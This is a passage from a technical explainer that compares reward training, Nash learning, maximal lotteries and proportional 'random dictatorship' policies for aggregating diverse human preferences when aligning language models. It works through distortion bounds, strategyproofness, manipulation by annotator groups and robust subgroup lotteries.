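$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big).$$

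The parameter $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in Nash-MD and SPPO) controls how reliably users choose the response with higher utility. At $\beta = 5$, a user picks an ideal response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, but picks a response whose utility is 0.1 higher than the alternative's only 62% of the time.

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with separate scores for each user, whereas reward training fits one set of scores to everybody.

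The *distortion* of a method is the largest value, over all populations, of the ratio

$$\frac{\max_y U(y)}{U(\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the method produces from unlimited comparisons. A method with distortion 2 always delivers at least half of the best average utility, and for some populations it delivers little more than half. Voting theorists introduced the measure to describe the loss from using rankings in place of utilities.

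### What the comparisons leave out

Pooled comparisons cannot reveal average utility, as the 60–40 split shows. With $\beta = 5$, every user might value the majority's answer 0.08 above the minority's and so pick it 60% of the time. The majority's answer is then better on average. But the same split would arise if 30% of users valued the minority's answer at 1 and the majority's at 0, while the other 70% valued the majority's answer at 0.35 and the minority's at 0. In that case the minority's answer is better, with an average of 0.30 against 0.25. Developers who receive one anonymous comparison from each user cannot tell these populations apart, however many users they ask.

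The cause is the shape of $\sigma$. Increasing the utility difference from 0 to 0.1 raises a user's choice probability from 50% to 62%, but increasing it from 0.9 to 1.0 raises the probability only from 98.9% to 99.3%. Strong preferences therefore count for less, per unit of utility, than weak ones. If the probability rose linearly with the utility difference, the pooled share would give the difference in average utility exactly. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with every non-linear relation between utility and choice.

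Gölz and colleagues use this to derive a limit on all methods. Suppose 10% of users value one specialist response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 90% value the specialist response at 0 and every other response at 0.044. With $\beta = 5$, every pair of responses then splits the population evenly. The specialist response has an average utility of 0.10 and each of the others about 0.04, but the comparisons don't reveal which response is the specialist one. If there are 100 responses, the one a method returns least often could be the specialist one, and the method would then return it at most 1% of the time. The best average utility would be about 2.5 times what the method delivers. This ratio approaches about 2.53 as the specialist response's supporters become rarer and the list of responses grows.

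This argument assumes one comparison per user. If developers knew which comparisons came from the same person, they might be able to use an elaborate rule to detect that some users consistently favour the specialist response. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit still applies to any rule that gives a Condorcet loser (a response that loses to every other by majority) no more than an equal share of the probability. Borda and the maximal lottery both meet this condition. More informative questions could remove the limit. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to recover the mix of user types, and that response times can provide information about how strong a person's preference is.

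### The guarantee for the maximal lottery

The maximal lottery reaches this limit exactly. The proof bounds the curve $\sigma$ with straight lines, because the average of a linear expression equals the expression evaluated at the average. Here $t = u(x) - u(y)$ is one user's difference in utility.

- If $t \ge 0$, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so $\sigma(\beta t) - \tfrac12 \le \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,t$.
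- If $t \le 0$, the curve lies below the straight line joining its values at $t = -1$ and $t = 0$, so $\sigma(\beta t) - \tfrac12 \le \big(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12\big)\,t$.

The slope $\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12$ is never larger than $\tfrac{\beta}{4}$, and utilities are never negative. In both cases, therefore,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u(x) - u(y))\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u(x) - \big(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12\big)\,u(y).$$

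Averaging over all users gives

$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,U(x) - \big(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12\big)\,U(y).$$

Now let $p$ be a maximal lottery and $y^*$ the response with the highest average utility. No response beats a maximal lottery, so when $x$ comes from $p$ and $y = y^*$, the left side is at least zero on average. Hence

$$0 \le \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,U(p) - \big(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12\big)\,U(y^*),$$

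and rearranging yields

$$\frac{U(y^*)}{U(p)} \;\le\; \frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}.$$

This bound, $R_\beta$, is about 2.53 at $\beta = 5$, so the lottery always delivers at least 39% of the best average utility. Gölz and colleagues suggest choosing $\beta$ by asking how often a user would pick a worthless response over an ideal one. If the answer is 1%, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

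The proof requires only that $p$ does not lose to the best response, not that $p$ is random, so always returning a Condorcet winner gives the same guarantee. The proof requires a lottery only in a cycle, because any single response might then lose to the best one.

Less noise makes the guarantee weaker. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $R_\beta$ approaches 1, and for large $\beta$ it is close to $\beta/2$. This is because noisy choices reveal how strong preferences are. A population that slightly prefers $x$ splits almost evenly, while one that strongly prefers it splits less evenly. If people always pick the response they like better, slight and strong preferences produce the same choices. For that classical setting, Gölz and colleagues recall that the distortion of even randomised rules grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses.

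### Reward training without a KL limit

Without a constraint keeping the policy close to a reference, reward training returns the Borda winner, and DPO has the same distortion. The table describes a population at $\beta = 5$ for which Borda does badly, adapted from a construction by Gölz and colleagues.

| Share of users | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
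| 4% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 91% | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Average utility | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.023 |

Response 1 beats response 2 with 50.1% and response 3 with 51.4%, so the maximal lottery always returns it. Response 3 beats response 2 with 50.4%. Suppose 90% of the sampled responses are response 2, and the other two make up 5% each. Most comparisons are then against response 2, and response 3 does better in these than response 1 does. Response 3 therefore gets the highest reward, and the trained policy delivers about a third of the best average utility. If the three responses were sampled equally, reward training would return response 1, as the lottery does. But if the list contained eighteen versions of response 2 alongside the other two responses, equal sampling would produce the same bad result.

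Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda's distortion is at most $R_\beta^2$, which is roughly $\beta^2/4$ for large $\beta$. They also prove that for large $\beta$ the distortion is at least about $\beta$, twice the value for the lottery. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, closed most of this gap by proving an upper bound of $2R_\beta$. They count all opponents equally, but their bound also covers uneven sampling because duplicate responses can imitate any sampling frequencies and the bound does not depend on the number of responses. The table combines the two papers' results, using whichever upper bound is lower.

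| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a worthless response over an ideal one | Lottery's distortion | Reward training, at least | Reward training, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

The lottery still has an advantage under the newer result, but a smaller one. Under the older bound, reward training's distortion could be as high as 6.4 at $\beta = 5$, and the ratio of that bound to the lottery's kept growing with $\beta$. Without a KL limit, reward training's worst case is now known to be at most twice as bad as the lottery's. The two worst cases are almost the same when users choose very noisily.

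Alipour and Goyal also analyse Copeland, the rule behind majority labels. It has the same upper bound on distortion as Borda and nearly the same lower bound, so majority labels bring no improvement by this measure. Any deterministic rule that uses only the margins, rounded to a fixed precision, has a distortion of at least about $\tfrac58\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. The lottery's is about $\tfrac12\beta$, so randomising improves the worst case by at least a fifth compared with these rules.

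Random dictatorship also randomises, but its distortion grows in proportion to the number of responses. Suppose one response is worth slightly more than nothing to everyone and 99 others are worth nothing. Users' first choices are almost evenly spread over all 100, so random dictatorship returns the useful response only about 1% of the time. The maximal lottery always returns the useful response, because that response wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with each of the others.

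### When the policy has to stay near a reference

Reward training does much worse when the policy may move only a limited KL divergence from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues construct populations in which its distortion grows exponentially in $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, their construction looks like this:

| Share of users | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 in 2,200 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
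| everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Almost every comparison in the data involves response 3, which nearly everybody loves. Response 2 wins 0.050% of its comparisons with response 3, thanks to its few devoted supporters, and response 1 wins 0.035%. The fitted reward therefore ranks response 2 above response 1, although people prefer response 1 in 73% of direct comparisons between the two. Those comparisons are too rare to affect the fit.

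This would do no harm if the policy could return response 3, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy returns responses 1 and 2 half the time each, and response 3 so rarely that the KL limit prevents the trained policy from moving to it. A limit of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ is just enough to move from an even split to always returning one of the two. Reward training moves to response 2, which has an average utility of about 0.0005, when response 1 would have given 0.1, about 220 times as much.

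Under the same limit, Nash learning uses the direct comparison between responses 1 and 2 and mostly returns response 1. Its general guarantee follows from the proof for the maximal lottery. If both players must stay within the limit, the equilibrium policy does not lose to any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Substituting that policy for $y^*$ in the proof gives the same bound $R_\beta$. The argument also works for other measures of distance from the reference, as long as the permitted policies form a closed convex set.

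The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the data and the reference policy. Response 3 dominates the comparisons, but the reference policy almost never produces it. Developers who compare responses sampled from the reference policy avoid this mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of reward training is in that case.

The result for reward training is worse still if developers do not draw the two responses in a comparison independently. The proof uses a chain of responses in which each one beats the one before but has a lower average utility. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and every user values the first response at 1/3. The second is worth nothing to a third of users and about 0.49 to the rest. It wins 51% of comparisons with the first because two-thirds of users prefer it, but its average utility is 0.325 instead of 0.333. Repeating this step, with a different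 third of users losing out, lowers the average towards zero. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted reward rises along it and the policy returns the last response. A long enough chain makes the loss arbitrarily large at any fixed $\beta$, even without a KL limit. The lottery's guarantee still holds as long as every pair appears in the data at least occasionally.

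Public leaderboards can face the same problem. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked language model could be much less useful on average than another, but they do not estimate whether this has happened.

### The benchmark under a KL penalty

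The guarantee carries over from a fixed limit to the usual KL penalty with a small change to the proof. Let $\pi^*$ be the regularised equilibrium of Nash learning with penalty weight $\tau$, $\mu$ the reference policy and $q$ any other policy. At equilibrium, $q$ cannot do better than $\pi^*$ once both have paid their penalties, so

$$P(\pi^* \succ q) - \tfrac12 \;\ge\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \mu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \mu).$$

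If $q$ is no further from the reference than $\pi^*$ is, the right side is at least zero, so $\pi^*$ does not lose to $q$. The rest of the proof applies as before. The equilibrium's average utility is therefore at least $1/R_\beta$ times that of any policy no further from the reference than $\pi^*$ is.

In the 60–40 split where the minority cares a great deal, the minority's answer has an average utility of 0.30 and the majority's has 0.25. At $\tau = 0.1$ with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium policy gives the majority's answer 73% of the time, for an average utility of 0.26. Policies at least as close to the reference policy give that answer between 27% and 73% of the time. The best of them gives the minority's answer 73% of the time, for an average utility of 0.29. Always giving the minority's answer would achieve 0.30, but that policy is excluded from the comparison because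 it is farther from the reference policy.

The guarantee means less as the penalty gets stronger. A policy that never moves from the reference is compared only with itself, so it matches its benchmark however bad the reference is. The theorem is therefore about how well a method uses the distance it moves from the reference, and developers still have to decide how far the policy should move.

### How much the worst case matters

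The lottery has a better worst case than reward training, but it gives lower average utility for some populations. Suppose two of the five voters in the three-colour experiment value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0, while the other three value blue at 1, red at 0.65 and green at 0. With $\beta = 5$, blue wins 51.4% of comparisons with red and also beats green, so the lottery always returns blue, for an average utility of 0.60. Reward training with equal sampling follows the Borda rule, which favours widely acceptable responses, so it returns red, for an average utility of 0.79.

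The worst ratios also come from peculiar populations, in which nearly all users get almost nothing from any available response and the majorities are tiny. In the three-response population at $\beta = 5$, response 1 leads response 2 by so little that developers would need about half a million comparisons of that pair for the sampling error to be as small as the lead. The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility. If even the worst response were worth 0.5 to everyone, no method could have a distortion above 2, which is better than the lottery's guarantee at $\beta = 5$.

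The theorem treats one prompt at a time and assumes that the policy can take any permitted distribution. It also assumes that training finds the exact equilibrium, which self-play on a language model does not. The proof shows what a small failure costs. If some permitted opponent beats the policy with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, but none does better than that, the guarantee becomes

$$U(\pi) \ge \frac{U(y^*)}{R_\beta} - \frac{4\varepsilon}{\beta}.$$

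At $\beta = 5$, losing to an opponent by 52 to 48 lowers average utility by at most 0.016. That is a small reduction when the best response has an average utility of 0.8. In the three-response population, however, the best response averages only 0.07, and the same reduction lowers the guaranteed average utility from 0.028 to 0.012.

Reward training may look better under more realistic assumptions. Halpern and colleagues list a 2026 follow-up by Kazusato Oko, Haghtalab and others, with a title that includes a description of RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab was one of the three researchers behind the original result. The average-utility case for the lottery is strongest when the comparison data differ greatly from what the policy can return, because the lottery's guarantee still holds there, while reward training has no guarantee that is independent of how the data are sampled.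 Nobody has yet shown an exponential gap when developers sample both responses independently from the reference policy.

The measure assumes that one user's utility of 1 equals another's and that everyone has the same $\beta$, although a user who clicks carelessly produces the same data as one who barely cares which answer wins. An average can also hide who benefits. In the 60–40 split with a devoted minority, the lottery delivers 83% of the best average utility, but the 30% of users who care most receive an answer that is worth nothing to them. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population.

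## Answering in proportion to the size of each group

In the 60–40 split, reward maximisation and the maximal lottery both leave 40% of people never getting the answer they want, which can happen even when average utility is high. A rival idea is that each response's probability should be proportional to the share of people who like it best. The simplest rule of this kind is random dictatorship, which picks one person uniformly at random and returns that person's favourite. It reproduces the 60–40 split, and in the three-group population it gives A 40%, B 35% and C 25%. Preference matching has a similar aim, but it uses Bradley–Terry scores, which cannot describe the three-group cycle.

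### Why honesty pays under random dictatorship

Nobody can gain by lying on their ballot under a random dictatorship. Your ballot only has an effect if the draw picks you, and the rule then returns whatever you put first, so you do best by putting your real favourite there.

A randomised rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities lie behind their ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed independently in the 1970s that, with three or more alternatives, a strategyproof deterministic rule either always follows one fixed person or makes some alternatives impossible to choose. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) restates a consequence of Gibbard's 1977 work on randomised rules, that random dictatorship with equal chances is the only strategyproof rule that treats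 all voters equally and always chooses an alternative that everybody ranks first whenever there is one. Dropping the equal-treatment requirement adds only random dictatorships that draw some voters more often than others.

The theorem applies only when there are at least three alternatives. With two, majority rule is also strategyproof, so strategyproofness is no reason to prefer random dictatorship in the 60–40 case.

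The result also holds under some changes to the setting. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*, study rules that return a shortlist, from which a later procedure picks the winner. If voters may hold different beliefs about which options on the list are likely to win, random dictatorships are again the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity. If every option on the list is treated as equally likely to win and there are at least four alternatives, the rule may also draw two people and shortlist both their favourites.

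### Manipulating a maximal lottery

Maximal lotteries treat voters equally and respect unanimity, so by Gibbard's theorem someone can sometimes gain by lying. For example, suppose the three-group population has 100 members, and some of the 35 who rank B first, C second and A last claim to prefer C to B. B's margin over C is 50 when everyone is honest, and each lie lowers it by two. In a three-way cycle, A's probability is proportional to that margin, so the lies make the liars' last choice less likely.

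| Number of people who lie | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 49.0% | 20.4% | 30.6% |
| 24 | 3.8% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| all 35 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Even one person who lies benefits, whatever their utilities, because both of the responses they prefer to A become more likely. B's probability rises because B has lost support, so the rule violates *monotonicity*, the requirement that moving a response up in someone's ranking must never lower its probability. If all 35 people lie, however, C becomes the Condorcet winner, which is a bad result for anyone in the group who likes C only slightly better than A.

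The voters who lie need to know that the majorities form a cycle and roughly how large those majorities are. Lederer counts this need for information among the harms of manipulable rules, because some voters have more resources than others for learning how people will vote. A paid annotator has little reason to seek this information, but an organised group that cares about a chatbot's political answers might.

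Assuming more about people's utilities doesn't make Condorcet-consistent rules strategyproof. Lederer proves that with four or more alternatives, every such rule is open to manipulation even if each ranking could come from only one utility function, given a mild symmetry condition. He also shows that such assumptions allow less random versions of random dictatorship. One of his rules returns a response with certainty if all but $k$ voters rank it first, and otherwise follows random dictatorship. It is strategyproof for people who like their favourite much more than anything else. With $k = 5$, someone who values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0 has no reason to lie if they value their second choice at no more than 1/6.

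### What anonymous comparisons leave open

To run a random dictatorship, developers need to know people's favourites. They could ask people to pick one from a fixed list of responses, but preference datasets mostly contain single comparisons, with no record of which ones came from the same person. Three responses have three pairwise win rates but six possible rankings. Because the shares of people holding each ranking add up to one, there are five unknown numbers, which three win rates cannot determine, so different populations can have identical win rates.

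Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example with responses 1, 2 and 3.

| Ranking | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | one third | two thirds |
| 2, 1, 3 | one third | none |
| 3, 1, 2 | one third | none |
| 3, 2, 1 | none | one third |

In both populations, two-thirds of people prefer response 1 to response 2, two-thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 2 to 3. Random dictatorship would return each response a third of the time in the first population. In the second, it would return response 1 two-thirds of the time and never return response 2. No method that uses only the win rates can match random dictatorship in both populations, however many comparisons it has.

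### Bounding the shares

The win rates still limit what the shares can be. Everybody whose favourite is $y_i$ prefers it to each other response, so their share $w_i$ can't exceed any of its win rates. Kim and colleagues take the lowest of these as an upper bound:

$$w_i \le u_i = \min_{y \ne y_i} P(y_i \succ y).$$

They then set the policy in proportion to the bounds:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{u_1 + \dots + u_M},$$

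where $M$ is the number of responses.

In the three-group population, A's lowest win rate is 40%, against C. B's is 35%, against A, and C's is 25%, against B. These upper bounds add up to exactly 100%, so each share must equal its bound, and the comparisons here determine the true shares. The policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the same as random dictatorship. It also reproduces the 60–40 split exactly, with no penalty weight to tune.

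Usually the bounds add up to more than one. In the pair of populations with identical win rates, the bounds are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the policy returns response 1 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Response 1 then gets three-quarters of its share in the second population, and responses 2 and 3 get three-quarters of theirs in the first. These probabilities are chosen to protect against the worst case. Any single share might be as large as its bound, so in the worst case response $i$ gets a fraction $\pi(y_i)/u_i$ of its share. Raising one of these fractions means lowering another, so the smallest is as large as possible when all are equal.

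Every response therefore gets at least $1/(u_1 + \dots + u_M)$ times the share of people who like it best. Developers can compute this guarantee from the data, but it can be weak when there are many responses. If every pair splits the population evenly, each bound is one half and the guarantee is $2/M$, or 2% for 100 responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on win rates can guarantee more than $2/M$ for every population, because half the people might rank one response first and the other half rank it last. In less extreme simulations, with 1,000 people and 20 responses, the guarantee averaged 0.34.

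A guaranteed fraction for each group does not keep the groups in order. Another of the paper's populations shows how this can go wrong:

| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 10% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 30% |

The bounds are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, so the policy returns response 1 with probability 23% and response 2 with probability 31%. Yet response 1 is the favourite of three times as many people as response 2, and a majority prefers it to response 2.

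Near-duplicate answers also distort the result. Adding a second, equally liked version of B to the three-group example gives each version a bound of 0.35. The two together then receive 52% of the probability, up from 35%, although nobody's opinion has changed. Random dictatorship would leave B's total at 35%. The distortion occurs even when every answer has the same number of paraphrases. With ten equally liked versions of each answer in the 60–40 split, a version of the majority's answer wins only half its comparisons with the other versions of that answer, so its bound falls to 0.5. The minority's versions keep theirs at 0.4, and the policy moves to 56–44. For a language model, the method therefore needs a way to group texts that express the same answer before counting each answer's supporters.

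### Proportionality and limits on manipulation

Kim and colleagues judge rules by four axioms, two of which are new. The two familiar ones are monotonicity and a form of Pareto efficiency, under which, if everybody prefers one response to another, the preferred response must be at least as likely.

*Population-proportional alignment* requires the probability of each response to be at least $\alpha$ times the share of people who rank it first. The factor $\alpha$ may depend on the population but must be positive, so in its weakest form the axiom only requires that every person's favourite response have some chance of being chosen. Reward maximisation and the maximal lottery violate even this weak form, because with two responses both always choose the one the majority prefers.

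*Population-bounded manipulability* limits what a group with the same favourite can achieve by lying about the rest of its ranking. The probability that the rule chooses that favourite must stay below $\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2$, where $w$ is the group's true share of the population, $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two constants add up to one. A group therefore can't guarantee that its favourite is chosen unless it makes up the whole population.

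Reward maximisation violates this axiom too. Suppose 30% of people rank the responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 1, 3, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 1 has the highest Borda score. If the 45% claim to rank response 1 last, response 2 overtakes it, and the policy always returns their favourite.

A maximal lottery can respond almost as strongly to a lie by a smaller group. Suppose three groups, with shares of 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3%, favour responses 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and each is evenly divided over the other two responses. Response 1 is the Condorcet winner. If everyone in the third group then claims to prefer response 2 to response 1, this creates a cycle, and the lottery's probability of returning response 3 rises from 0% to 94%. Under the proportional policy, the same lie raises that probability from 33.2% to 37.1%.

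Under the proportional policy, a group with share $w$ can raise its favourite's probability to at most $(1 + w)/2$, which is two-thirds for a third of the population. The limit is often lower in practice. A group that isn't a majority can't raise its favourite above 50% if that favourite has a bound $u_i$ of one half or less. These guarantees are weaker than strategyproofness, which Gibbard's theorem rules out here because the policy treats people equally, respects unanimity and isn't a random dictatorship. The analysis assumes that each group cares only about its first choice. The axiom of proportionality has the same limitation, because it ignores whether a group's second choice is almost as good as its first or nearly worthless.

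### From proportions to the Condorcet winner

Proportionality and Condorcet consistency conflict as soon as two answers split a population unevenly, because the second requires a probability of zero for an answer that some people put first. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter, here called $\kappa$, that moves the policy gradually from one goal to the other:

$$\pi(y_i) \propto u_i\, e^{\kappa u_i}.$$

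| $\kappa$ | Majority's answer, 60–40 split | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 5 | 80% | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| 20 | 99% | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the limit of large $\kappa$, the policy returns the response with the highest bound, which is the one that does best against its toughest opponent. A Condorcet winner beats every opponent and every other response loses to it, so the limit is Condorcet-consistent. In a cycle, the limit differs from the maximal lottery. For the three-group population it always returns A, although 60% of people prefer C to A. Raising $\kappa$ therefore moves the policy towards a deterministic rule, which removes the mixing in populations where no response has majority support against all others.

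### Tests on films and on text

An earlier version of the paper tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people from the MovieLens dataset. The researchers sampled 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs and averaged the results. They measured how often people preferred a policy's film to a random one. They also measured the proportionality level, the smallest ratio of the policy's probability of choosing a film to the share of people who rank that film first.

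Reward training won 77.8% of comparisons and Nash learning 77.7%, both with a proportionality level of zero. The proportional policy won 59.9% with a level of 0.49. As $\kappa$ rose, its win rate climbed to 77.8% and its proportionality fell to zero. The researchers also let one group at a time lie as effectively as it could. On average, lying raised the probability of the group's favourite by 5.5 percentage points under reward training, 1.7 points under Nash learning and 0.09 points under the proportional policy with $\kappa = 1$. All of these patterns, which were found using real people's preferences, match the theory's predictions.

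The method is harder to apply to text, because nobody can list all the opponents of a response. Kim and colleagues train a *selector* that reads a response and gives high probability to the opponents most likely to beat it. The response's win rate against those opponents estimates $u_i$, and a second phase trains the policy towards the formula. Both phases include a KL penalty.

The language-model test in the same earlier version used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. Two simulated groups of users disagreed about the expertise, informativeness or style of answers, and another language model supplied their judgements. The table compares the results with those of DPO, the version of reward training that skips the reward model. Win rates are against the reference policy.

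| Subject of disagreement | Win rate, $\kappa = 0$ | $\kappa = 100$ | DPO | Proportionality, $\kappa = 0$ | $\kappa = 100$ | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expertise | 76.1% | 76.6% | 77.0% | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| informativeness | 82.7% | 86.9% | 82.1% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| style | 84.4% | 87.2% | 83.2% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Kim and colleagues describe these results as comparable to DPO and as encouraging initial evidence that the method scales. But the results show almost no advantage on proportionality. DPO does as well on informativeness and better on style. Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 100 barely changes the proportionality level, although the formula should produce an almost deterministic policy at $\kappa = 100$. If each group wanted just one answer, the level at $\kappa = 0$ should in theory be 1. The measured levels are far lower, though they also depend on a language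 model's estimate of which group each response suits. The film experiment is good evidence for the voting rule, but the text experiment doesn't yet show that training can make a language model follow it.

### Should a contested question be settled by lot?

The main argument for drawing an answer in proportion to its support is fairness. Karmokar and colleagues mention *ex-ante* fairness, meaning fairness before the draw, as a reason for institutions to use lotteries. Under majority rule, the 40% have no chance of hearing their own answer. Under random dictatorship, each person has the same chance of deciding what the model returns. This gives people equal influence, whereas a coin toss would give the two answers equal chances regardless of their support.

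A proportional policy also keeps less popular answers in circulation when millions of people ask one system the same question, whereas a deterministic policy gives them all the same answer. Its probabilities change smoothly with support, so if support for an answer rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, the probability of giving that answer rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

Proportional answers can satisfy fewer people, however. In the 60–40 split, a policy that always returns the majority's answer gives 60% of users the one they prefer. The proportional policy draws its answer without regard to who is asking, so a user gets their preferred answer with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$, or 52%. On average, it satisfies eight fewer users in every hundred so that the minority's answer is sometimes returned. Someone who cares only about how many users are satisfied should reject the proportional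 policy. A system that knew which group a user belonged to could do better than either policy.

Another drawback is inconsistency. A person who asks the 60–40 question twice gets two different answers 48% of the time. In the three-group population, this happens 66% of the time under random dictatorship and 62% under the maximal lottery. Variety may be welcome in a recipe or a poem, but a user who gets two different answers about whether a contract clause is fair will reasonably conclude that the system can't be relied on. Developers could make one draw per user and keep to it, but each user would then always hear the same side, without knowing that a lottery had assigned it.

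Random dictatorship also returns extreme answers in proportion to their support. If one person in a thousand favours a cruel reply and the other 999 rank it last, about a thousand of every million users will receive it. Lederer cites a theorem by Jean-Pierre Benoît that every strategyproof rule sometimes has a chance of returning an alternative that all voters but one rank last. Lederer considers this much randomness unacceptable for many applications, and adds that chance seems especially inappropriate when there is a clear winner. The maximal lottery is safer in this respect because it never returns a response outside the Smith set. Developers could get similar protection by first restricting the draw to reasonable answers, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest.

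The fairness argument has little force on matters of fact, because a false answer does not deserve a share of the responses. Votes about a fact are useful as evidence, and a lottery discards most of that evidence. Suppose 101 people each independently have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A randomly drawn person is right 60% of the time, while the majority is right about 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which supports majority rule wherever a correct answer exists and people are more often right than wrong. Many real questions mix fact and value, so a developer who wanted to use lotteries only for values would first have to separate the two.

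### Objections to preferences as the target

Another criticism applies to every rule for combining preferences, with or without a lottery. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a comparison records only the result. An annotator who picks the blunter of two answers may value honesty or enjoy rudeness, but is counted in the 40% either way. Adding up such choices may therefore not reflect what is good for people or what they could accept as justified. The paper also objects that annotation conflates judgements about one norm, such as helpfulness, with what a person prefers all things considered.

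Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with normative standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. For the contested question, this would mean asking people how an assistant should handle questions on which people disagree, instead of asking which answer they prefer. The 60% and the 40% might well agree on how the assistant should handle such questions.

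Random dictatorship addresses only one of their complaints, that optimising aggregate preferences gives people an incentive to misreport. A defender of voting rules can reply that negotiation may fail. If the stakeholders don't agree on a standard, somebody has to choose a procedure for settling the matter, and that choice raises the same questions about majorities, minorities and manipulation. This reply supports keeping a fair voting rule in reserve, but it doesn't show that the rule should choose individual answers.

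*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the agreement-based alternative. Its ideal is a decision that the affected parties would agree to. Working this out takes a lot of time and computing power, so a system would use less demanding approximations when either is short. One claimed advantage is that nobody simply imposes their view on others. Random dictatorship gives everyone an equal chance to impose their view, but one person's view still prevails completely in each draw.

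*Position* (2026), a workshop paper on pluralistic alignment, goes further and rejects aggregated preferences altogether, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. On that view, making a policy match each group's share more closely only makes it better at reproducing the flaws in the groups' preferences.

The system may also have partly caused the shares it is trained to match. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences through interaction, so a system could match a snapshot of those preferences either by respecting its users or by having shaped what they want. Suppose a tenth of users adopt whatever answer they receive. A policy that always gives the majority's answer shrinks the minority from 40% to 36% in one round, and further in each later round. A proportional policy leaves the split at 60–40 on average.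 It shifts opinion less than majority rule does, but it would preserve a split created by an earlier model just as it would one that people had reached by themselves.

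## Lotteries that protect subgroups

The rules discussed so far ignore which group a person belongs to, so a policy can do well across the whole population while badly serving speakers of one language or people of one age. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the lottery but judge it by how well it does in each group identified in the data.

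### The worst case over groups and opponents

Each group $k$ has its own matrix of majority margins, $M^{(k)}$. The robust value of a lottery $p$ is its lowest expected margin in any group against any response:

$$V(p) = \min_k\,\min_y\,\sum_x p(x)\,M^{(k)}(x,y).$$

A *robust lottery* makes $V(p)$ as large as possible. The value cannot exceed zero, because an opponent that uses the same lottery ties with it in every group. With only one group, a robust lottery is a maximal lottery.

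A robust lottery always exists. For a fixed group and opponent, the margin is linear in $p$. The minimum of finitely many linear functions is continuous, so it has a maximum on the set of all lotteries, which a linear program finds.

Suppose everyone in one group prefers A to B and everyone in another prefers B to A. If the lottery returns A with probability $a$, its worst margin in the first group is $-(1-a)$, when compared with A. Its worst margin in the second group is $-a$, when compared with B. The lower of these margins is highest at $a = \tfrac12$, so the robust lottery returns each response with probability one half. It wins only 25% of comparisons in the worst case, but a policy that always returned A would lose every comparison with B in the second group.

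This calculation doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. If the first group is 90% of the population and the second 10%, the robust lottery still chooses A and B with probability one half each. The ordinary maximal lottery uses the pooled margin of A over B, which is 0.8, and always returns A.

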